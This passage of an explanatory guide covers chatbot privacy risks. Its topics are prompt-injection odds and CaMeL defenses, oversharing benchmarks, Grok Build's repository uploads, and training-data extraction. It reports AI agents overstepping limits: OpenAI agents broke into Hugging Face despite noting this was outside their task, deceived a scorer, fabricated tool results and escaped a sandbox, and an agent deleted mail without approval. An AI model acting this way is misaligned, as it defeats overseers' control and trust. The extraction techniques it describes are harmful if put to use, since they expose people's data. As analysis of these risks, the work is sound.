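Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro faced the same scenarios, and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models, so the difference between 0.5% and 8.5% probably reflects the models themselves. Neither figure measures a user's chance of being robbed through an email. Real attackers rarely know the whole conversation, which makes their task harder, but they can spread an attack over several messages, which the competition didn't allow.

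### Many attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

As with jailbreaks, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, 100 attempts give about 10%, but 1,000 give about 63%. A tenfold improvement in the model therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a small obstacle if a program writes the emails. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, 24 independent attempts would give about an even chance of success.

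The formula also shows why readers need to know what a percentage measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is only 0.41%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth, but in the test this took 200, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always worked in one scenario out of five and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% after one attempt or 200. Results were also uneven across scenarios in the 2026 competition, where people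 made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but broke only 13 of the 37 scenarios included in its results.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth may be much better than the first. An attacker can practise on their own account with the same assistant and send the patient only the version that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. Someone who sends a tested attack to a thousand patients may therefore rob hundreds of them, or almost none if the provider has just fixed the flaw.

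Providers can make it harder for attackers to practise. David C advises developers to log what a model does and look for failed requests to its tools, which may come from an attacker still refining an attack. This works only if the attacker practises on the provider's service. Anyone can practise privately on a model with published weights, but attacks developed this way may not carry over to other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

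### Whether the problem can be solved

Neither David C nor OpenAI expects anyone to solve prompt injection completely. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier went further and wrote that no AI agent was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). CaMeL's designers, however, claim that it is provably secure for the tasks it can complete.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because David C's doubts concern the model itself and he recommends safeguards outside it. He names the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on that approach. Dziemian and colleagues also call for such designs, after finding one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The main disagreement is over how much useful work an assistant can do while the security guarantee holds.

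CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't change the planned steps or get around the interpreter's rules, but not that the information is true. In the appointment example, the stranger can't redirect the message, but the quarantined model may extract a false date from the forged reminder, and the interpreter will send that date to the patient's sister.

An attacker can still steal data if the rules don't cover every way it can leave. Suppose the patient asks for a summary of the last ten emails, including the stranger's and the one with the test result. If the quarantined model reads them together, the stranger's text can influence what the model writes about the others, and the model might include the test result in the address of an image. The planned steps haven't changed, but the app could leak the result when it displays the summary. The rules therefore have to cover displaying replies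 as well.

CaMeL's interpreter runs programs written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. For example, an error can change which step runs next, so private information that causes the error may affect what an outsider can observe. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with simpler conditions and limited loops, which would be easier to check but would make the planner less flexible.

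The guarantee also depends on correctly identifying which text is trustworthy. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a patient pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planning model reads any text planted in that email. A similar problem arises when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines how text that an attacker has planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, it may base its plan on the attacker's text.

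CaMeL therefore offers good protection for a request like the appointment message, where the patient names the task and the recipient in advance. It offers much less for an assistant that reads new mail overnight and decides for itself what to do about it. In such cases, David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears that companies will learn this slowly, as they did with SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

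## Assistants that leak or overstep without an attacker

An assistant can reveal private information even when nobody attacks it. Suppose the patient asks it to tell a manager that they will miss Thursday's meeting. The assistant finds the reason in the clinic's email and sends the manager a polite message that mentions both the follow-up visit and the test result behind it.

Someone who fears that a chatbot will "lose control" may mean this kind of oversharing or another kind of failure. A chatbot can produce offensive or bizarre replies, as Bing's chatbot and Grok have. An agent can use more access than its user meant to give it. It can also go past a limit it has acknowledged in its own written reasoning, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company. That break-in fits the phrase best, but oversharing and excess access are more likely to affect someone who uses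 a chatbot for email.

### Offensive and erratic replies

In February 2023, the month its system prompt leaked, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also threatened to expose the personal information of Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its internal rules. It could not have carried out the threat, because although it could search the web, it had no private records about him and no way to publish anything.

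Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone. It also said the chatbot sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions. This fits how the model works, since each odd reply stays in the context and makes another more likely. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions.

In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the model that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to an employee's unauthorised change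 to the system prompt.

Only xAI could examine its own software, so outsiders have to take much of its account on trust. If that account is right, Grok roughly followed its instructions, and the failure lay with the people who controlled them. Neither Microsoft nor xAI reported that these replies had exposed private data. Rude replies are alarming to read, but they are little evidence of whether a chatbot will leak private information.

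### How researchers test for oversharing

Tests of oversharing build on the theory of contextual integrity. A typical test works like this:

1. Researchers invent a person and put facts about them in an assistant's memory or mailbox.
2. They decide which facts each recipient needs. A manager needs the date of an absence but not the diagnosis.
3. They give the assistant a harmless task, such as writing to the manager, and nobody tries to trick it.
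4. They check which facts appear in the message.

A good test also checks whether the assistant did the task, because one that sent an empty message would never leak anything.

*PrivacyLens*, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, found that models were much better at answering questions about whether a disclosure was acceptable than at avoiding unacceptable ones in messages they wrote themselves. A model can therefore explain correctly why a manager shouldn't see a test result and then include the result in an email to that manager.

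| Test | What the assistant does | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyLens* (2024) | Carries out a task that involves sending or posting something | Cases with a leak, despite an instruction to protect privacy | GPT-4: 26%; Llama 3 70B: 39% |
| *CIMemories* (2025) | Draws on over 100 remembered facts about a user while doing various tasks | Facts revealed where they didn't belong | GPT-5: 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40; up to 69% for other models |
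| *MAGPIE* (2025) | Works with other agents, each of which holds secrets | Sensitive information revealed, despite an instruction not to | GPT-5: up to 35.1%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: up to 50.7% |

The percentages in different rows measure different things. If an assistant knows 20 facts that the manager shouldn't learn and reveals one of them, a test that counts facts records a 5% leak, while a test that counts messages records a failure. *MAGPIE* is also harder by design, because its agents need some of the private information to reach an agreement.

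*CIMemories* shows why a single test message can be misleading. GPT-5 leaked almost nothing in one task, but its total leakage grew with more tasks for the same person. The total reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model revealed different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

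OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their newer models may do better. The invented people's records also contain more secrets per page than most real mailboxes, and reasonable people disagree about what a manager should be allowed to know. These tests are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it happens to a particular user.

A developer can prevent some of these leaks without improving the model's judgement. To decline a meeting, the assistant only needs to know that the patient is busy on Thursday. If the software supplies only that fact from the calendar, the message can't contain the test result. The shoe shop's safer design protected Ann's address in the same way.

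### The coding tool that copied whole projects

xAI's Grok Build is an agent that programmers run on their own computers. It has to send some code to xAI, where the model runs. In July 2026, a researcher who uses the name cereblab recorded the tool's internet traffic and found that it was sending much more. As cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, explains, Grok Build was uploading entire repositories. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them.

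To check this, cereblab planted a canary in a project file and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. The tool uploaded the project anyway, and cereblab found the canary when it rebuilt the project from the intercepted upload. A test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

In another test, with a 12 GB folder of random files, the tool sent 192 KB to the model and more than 5 GB to storage before cereblab stopped it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses the company's newer name, put this at about 26,000 times more data than the task needed. The ratio depends on the size of the folder cereblab chose, so it is a poor guide to ordinary projects. But it does show that the model wasn't responsible, because most of the uploaded data never reached it. Uploads continued even after cereblab's account had reached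 its model usage limit. A separate part of xAI's software was copying the files, so training the model to be more careful would not have stopped the uploads.

Repositories often contain passwords and access keys. When Grok Build read a settings file containing fake ones, it sent them to xAI unmasked. A repository's history can also hold passwords that a programmer deleted long ago, so The Hacker News (2026) advised users to replace every credential the tool could have sent. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) quotes a user who reported running the tool in their home folder and seeing it upload their password manager's database, documents and photos.

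Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop Grok Build from uploading entire Git repositories, because that setting controls only whether xAI trains on the data. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex didn't upload whole repositories, so a coding agent can work without doing so.

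xAI turned the uploads off from its own servers, and cereblab saw none in six further tests on 13 July. Elon Musk promised that the company would delete all the data users had uploaded. xAI also published the tool's source code, in which Willison found that the remaining upload functions appeared to be disabled.

xAI admitted that it had kept data by default during the early beta, but said users had always been able to turn uploading off and that it had respected their choice, according to Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. That claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless xAI meant a different setting, which is possible because cereblab didn't try them all. The recordings prove that xAI received and stored the files, but not that anyone read them or trained a model on them. When Axios reported the promised deletion, it was unclear how many people the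 uploads had affected or how customers could check that their data was gone.

### Assistants at work and in the inbox

Confirmed leaks by workplace assistants are scarce, perhaps because a company seldom has to announce that its own employees saw too much. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails in people's sent and draft folders, although their employers had set rules to prevent this. Microsoft said the bug hadn't shown anyone information they weren't already allowed to see, but the employers' rules had still failed.

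A month later, Meta confirmed a leak that *The Information* had reported. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The employee followed its advice and made a change that exposed a large amount of company and user data, for about two hours, to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

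In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Yue said the inbox was too large for the agent's context, so the software had condensed the earlier text and lost her instruction.

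If she is right, her instruction was no longer in the agent's context, so the agent didn't defy her. A setting that prevented the agent from deleting mail would still have applied after the context was condensed. Similarly, for the patient's Gmail connection, "ask me first" is much safer as a permission than as a sentence in the chat.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. It didn't yet know which model the agents used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were involved.

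OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and intended to keep the agents separate from one another and from outside systems. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, as OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. Around 700 of them later took part in the attack.

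In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents were more often trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that a false solution would pass, than looking for answers to the test. Early reports had given the search for answers as the motive. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

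Hugging Face reported that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. OpenAI's later report lists four private code repositories, parts of private datasets and a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity test, so it probably wasn't a collection of personal details. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data, which would include ChatGPT conversations.

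Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had tried.

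The agents' quoted reasoning is stronger evidence than the estimates of how many agents had a particular motive, because the investigators relied on other AI agents to search about 1,300 long transcripts. These search agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them.

### Why an ordinary chatbot is different

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without the classifiers that OpenAI's products use. OpenAI had told all the agents to attack something, and some could work for days. None of these conditions apply when a patient asks ChatGPT to summarise an email.

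OpenAI later tested how much its product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they used the system prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI designed this test after the event and ran it itself, so the figure should be read with some caution. The result suggests that the software and instructions around a model greatly affect its behavior, which is reassuring only while a provider or operator keeps them in place.

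Consumer agents can still face a task they can't complete by permitted means. For example, a user might tell an agent to get a refund that the shop has already refused, then leave it running overnight. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they had more time to work. An agent that gives up and reports the refusal would be safer than one that keeps looking for another way.

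### Permission mistakes or loss of control

Most of these cases are permission mistakes. xAI's programmers wrote the code that uploaded the repositories, Copilot had a bug, and Yue's agent was able to delete her mail. Calling any of this "loss of control" makes an ordinary error sound mysterious and distracts from the people who could have prevented it.

The Hugging Face break-in could reasonably be described the same way. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and access to a shared service with security flaws. It also missed warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same kind of test and decided not to stop the run. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the agents pursued the goal OpenAI had set, and OpenAI failed to limit how they could pursue it.

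But poor permissions don't explain why agents continued after writing that an action was outside their task. They also had to get past barriers, and after OpenAI closed one weakness on 5 and 6 July, agents found another by 8 July. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made up tool results while developing ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI can't be said to have controlled its agents, because it didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

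Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers therefore doubt stronger security would be enough. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI had told a model to post some test results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model then read public instructions for participants to submit their work on GitHub. According to *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test and breached major AI platform*, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results there. The conflicting instructions could explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke out of the sandbox to do so.

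To tell a permission mistake from something worse, it helps to know what limit people had set, whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it, and whether the model had to get past a barrier.

| Case | Limit people had set | Acknowledged in the model's reasoning? | Barrier it got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | Not to open any files, in cereblab's test | Not relevant, because other software made the upload | None |
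| Yue's inbox | Wait for approval | Probably not, because the instruction had left the context | None |
| Slack results | Post only to Slack | Not reported | The sandbox |
| Hugging Face | Attack only the assigned target, in the intended way | Yes, by many agents | Several, at OpenAI and Hugging Face |

By these measures, "loss of control" fairly describes the Hugging Face break-in, even though permission mistakes made it possible. It may also describe the Slack case, but that depends on reasoning that OpenAI would have to publish. It doesn't describe the other two, even though Yue's was the only case in which a user watched an agent ignore her attempts to stop it.

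If an agent stops overstepping once someone corrects its permissions, the permissions were probably the main problem, but if it looks for another way round, its training is more likely the cause. OpenAI's review suggests that training was at least part of the cause, because attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run behind the research model, and training had sometimes rewarded them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate agents' motives and where they come from after serious incidents, preferably with outside researchers.

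Outsiders can seldom establish these facts alone, because the company running the agent holds the records. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to report certain events, including loss of control and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this duty would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company might not have had to report the break-in.

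## Whether a model can repeat one person's secrets to another

*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that Samsung's Device Solutions division found three cases in April 2023 of engineers putting sensitive company information into ChatGPT. According to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023), one employee had uploaded confidential source code while trying to fix a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. Samsung temporarily banned such tools in May.

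Nobody had attacked ChatGPT, and it had done what the engineers asked. Verdict reports that Samsung worried about outside companies keeping the data on their servers, where it would be hard to recover or delete, and perhaps exposing it to other users. One way that could happen is through training, so that something an engineer types today appears in a stranger's answer later. Five things have to happen first:

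1. The provider keeps the chat.
2. The provider selects it for training.
3. The secret survives any filtering of private material.
4. The model memorises the secret.
5. Someone gets the model to write it out.

The probability of a leak is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, so a leak can't be more likely than the least likely step. The providers' terms cover the first two steps. Outsiders know little about the third, and most of what they know about the last two comes from experiments.

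### Which chats providers keep and train on

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* gives ChatGPT's training defaults for each type of account. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) explains a change that required Claude's users to choose whether to allow training.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | The user has to choose |
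| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years if the user allows training; a 30-day period otherwise |
| Chats left out of training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default |

Claude's 30-day period and its default for business accounts come from MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic train on your data*, a secondary guide to Anthropic's terms. Gemini's terms are broadly similar, and all three companies may keep flagged chats for longer, according to ABC News.

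Opting out of training in ChatGPT applies only to new conversations, so a patient who opts out today does not withdraw last year's chats. Anthropic's 2025 terms applied to new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation could make it available for training.

When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down on a reply, Anthropic keeps the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. Anthropic separates this feedback from the user's ID before using it, but that alone would not remove a name the user typed in the chat.

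Samsung had more reason to worry in 2023 than a company with a business account has now. OpenAI could then train on what people typed into ChatGPT, and it had announced an opt-out only the week before Samsung's ban, Gordon reports. A business account now keeps a company's code out of training by default, though the provider may still store it unless the company has zero data retention.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't know what data companies remove from the chats they select or how they clean that data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees, recommends software that scrubs private data and cites the company's own Privacy Filter as an example.

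A filter can find a card number by its format, but a secret like "my brother doesn't know he's adopted" has no set format. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tried to detect secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of the data and removing sentences on which the models disagreed. The method missed some secrets, and it fails when the same secret appears in both halves.

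### How researchers measure memorisation

The usual test gives a model some text from its training data and checks whether it produces what came next. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a passage as extractable if the model, given the text that preceded it in training, reproduces it exactly while picking the most likely token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable.

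*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls memorised text *discoverable* if the model repeats it when given the words that came before it in the training data. A stranger usually doesn't know what came before someone else's secret, so the paper uses a separate term, *extractable*, for text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training data.

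Sometimes the attacker can guess the preceding text. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) considers bots trained on customers' requests. Such a bot may summarise each request in a fixed format, such as a restaurant's price range, food and area after the label "Belief State". An attacker who knows the format can prompt the bot with the label alone, without knowing anything the customer said.

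A model can also retain a secret too weakly to write it out. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues introduced *exposure* in *The Secret Sharer*. Researchers plant a random canary in the training data, then rank all the possible values by how likely the trained model considers them. The exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or about 13.3 bits, the maximum. A code ranked 100th scores about 6.6 bits, and one ranked 5,000th, about the rank expected by chance, scores 1 bit.

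A secret may not appear in a model's answer even if it ranks first among all the possibilities. In one experiment, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion, but it began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0. Someone who typed the opening words and accepted the likeliest digit each time would have got a wrong number. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities could search for the right number, but chat apps normally don't show those probabilities.

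### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The first large demonstration used GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 GB of public web text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with the model and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. OpenAI helped them check the samples, and more than 600 matched the training data word for word. One contained a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

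Some of the memorised text came from a single web page, but the model was trained on each passage more than once. The training run went through the whole collection about 12 times, and a page can repeat the same text several times.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to repeat one word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes stopped and produced what looked like ordinary web text. The researchers suspect the repetition affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, after which a model starts something new.

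The team spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. They also checked 15,000 of the attack's outputs and found memorised personal details in 16.9%. That rate does not apply to ChatGPT's normal answers. OpenAI later began flagging requests to repeat words forever as violations of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat words forever*.

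The passages ChatGPT reproduced probably came from its pretraining data, because a related model that OpenAI had probably fine-tuned on different data could complete 75% of those tested. The researchers checked ChatGPT's output against nine terabytes of public web data and, for a smaller sample, Google searches, so they would not have recognised someone's private chat if ChatGPT had printed it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, showed that safeguards in commercial chatbots still had gaps. Cooper (2026) recounts in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that Rando also used OpenAI's service for customising models to train a separate copy of ChatGPT, which then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles were already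 in the model's weights, and the customisation had weakened its safety training.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. If it refused, they tried random misspellings and other small changes to the instruction until one version worked. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

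| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Providers have since released newer models, but the results show that a commercial chatbot can store and reproduce a very long text despite its safeguards.

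Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that customised models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid because it includes any match of five or more words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall. The researchers generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, and five-word matches are likely to occur by coincidence in that much text. Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine.

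Proving that a model has memorised a private fact is similarly hard, because most private facts are much shorter than 37 words. A long random identifier can be convincing evidence by itself, since nobody would produce it by chance. But a model could write "Anna has diabetes" without ever having read about Anna.

### Why a book comes out more easily than a secret

A famous novel is copied and quoted many times online, and models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in their training data, but often reproduced those that appeared hundreds of times.

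GPT-Neo's 6-billion-parameter version completed 33% of the test passages when it received the 50 preceding tokens, and 65% when it received 450. Anyone can look up the start of a novel and give it to a model, but a stranger trying to extract a patient's test result wouldn't have the patient's earlier messages to type in.

Tests on small, old models may understate how much a large chatbot retains. When GPT-Neo models were ten times larger, the share of training passages they reproduced was 19 percentage points higher, in a sample chosen to include many repeated passages.

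The closest public test of what Samsung feared involved Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in that data between one and 10,000 times, then measured each phrase's "exposure", or how strongly the model had memorized it. The rarest phrases, about one in a billion training sequences, had negligible exposure. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, but the researchers still couldn't extract it. Smart Compose had only millions of parameters, far fewer than today's chatbots, so the same test on a current model could turn out differently.

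Schwarzschild and colleagues tested newer models and found that repetition matters much less when the user's message contains the secret. They studied *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model, on examples that each paired a user's message with a reply, and scored the model only on the reply. If a code appears in both the message and the reply, the model can score well by copying the code from the message without memorizing it.

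The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on a banking help-desk task with planted four-digit codes. When the code appeared in the customer's message, its median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 repetitions. When they removed the code from the message but left it in the reply, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 repetitions.

Most secrets that people type into a chatbot resemble the visible codes. The clinic's email may be an exception, because OpenAI may train on ChatGPT's summary of it but not on the email itself. If a training example contained the summary without the email, the model would have to predict the test result without seeing it, as with the removed codes. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it builds such examples for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

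A model can retain some information about a secret that appears only once in its training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with longer codes that they had removed from the images. When they also trained it on other codes that were repeated often, the codes shown just once had a median exposure of 7, which corresponds to a rank of about 160 among 20,000 candidates. But there were 8.8 trillion possible codes, so if the same proportion ranked ahead of the true one, an attacker would have to try about 70 billion before reaching it.

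The researchers warn that their artificial codes can't show the absolute risk to real private records, and that other prompts might extract more. The protection that copying provides may also disappear if a provider trains a model to predict users' messages as well as the replies, because the model would have to predict the secret where it first appears.

Some private details also appear many times. A person who asks a chatbot to polish every work email may paste in the same signature, with a name and phone number, hundreds of times.

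### No confirmed case so far

There is no publicly confirmed case of a chatbot revealing one user's chat to another because it was trained on that chat. Neither Gordon nor Jo reports that Samsung's code appeared in anyone else's answers.

The nearest claim comes from Cloudflare, which sells internet security services and writes that Amazon banned ChatGPT after finding answers that "seemed to resemble internal Amazon data". Gordon reports that Amazon was already warning its staff in January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months. For ChatGPT to have repeated an employee's message, that message would have had to be used in training and reach the released model within those two months. ChatGPT more likely gave a similar answer to a similar question, or drew on something already public.

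No case has been confirmed in four years of heavy use, which is some evidence that long, recognisable leaks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that short ones are rare, because someone who sees a stranger's name and illness in an answer can't tell whether the model memorised them or made them up. A software fault that shows one user's history to another could also look like a leak from training. Only the provider can check the answer against the training data.

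Providers could produce better evidence by planting canaries (made-up secrets) among the chats they train on and publishing each one's exposure, a measure of how strongly the model memorized it, as Google's researchers did for Smart Compose. Schwarzschild and colleagues would want such a test to vary whether the secret is visible and when it appears. A single low exposure could make a model look safer than it is. In gpt-oss-20b, codes shown eight times near the end of training had a median exposure of 13.3 when the size of the training adjustments stayed constant, but only 1.3 when it shrank over time.

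An attacker who already has someone's record may be able to learn something private about them without the model repeating it. In Drexel News Blog's *Q+A*, Yue Zhang, a security researcher at Drexel University, describes *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model had been trained only on the records of a clinic's patients, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they were a patient there. The same test would usually reveal far less if the model were a chatbot trained on much of the web.

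### Removing duplicates and adding noise

A provider can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text before training. The main difficulty is the computing needed to find every repeated passage in hundreds of gigabytes. The method also misses a lot. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but the model still memorised personal details. Removing duplicate chats wouldn't catch the repeated email signature either, because the rest of each email is different. The method also can't remove a secret that was typed only once.

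*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, A the training method and S any set of models it might produce. The method is differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, and ignoring δ, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this, the software limits how much each training example can change the weights and then adds random noise to the changes.

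In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues tested differential privacy on a small model. Without it, a planted number had an exposure of 31 and they could extract it. The strictest setting reduced the exposure to 1.1 but raised the model's prediction error (its "loss") by 44%, from 1.17 to 1.69. With far less noise, the exposure was 2.8 and the error rose by only 8%, but ε was so large that the mathematical guarantee was meaningless. Training with differential privacy took 10 to 100 times as long. Methods have improved since, but in 2022 Carlini and colleagues still described the technique as generally slow, expensive and harmful to a model's usefulness.

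The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient mentions a diagnosis in 50 chats and the provider treats each chat as a separate record, the limit for all 50 together is much weaker, e^(50ε) instead of e^ε. Treating everything from one user as a single record applies the e^ε limit to all 50 chats together, but it usually requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Patients who turn training off before their first chat don't have to rely on these methods.

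## Exposed databases, account mix-ups and public share links

Turning off training doesn't remove the stored copy of a chat, and that copy can reach strangers even if no model memorises it. A company may leave its storage open to the internet, its software may send one user's data to another, or a user may press "Share" and publish more than they intended. These are ordinary web software failures that online shops and photo sites had long before chatbots.

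### Storage that anyone could read

Developers of chat apps usually store users' conversations in a database or file store rented from a cloud company, and they set the rules for who can read it. If those rules allow public access, anyone who finds the address can download the contents without fooling the model or stealing a password.

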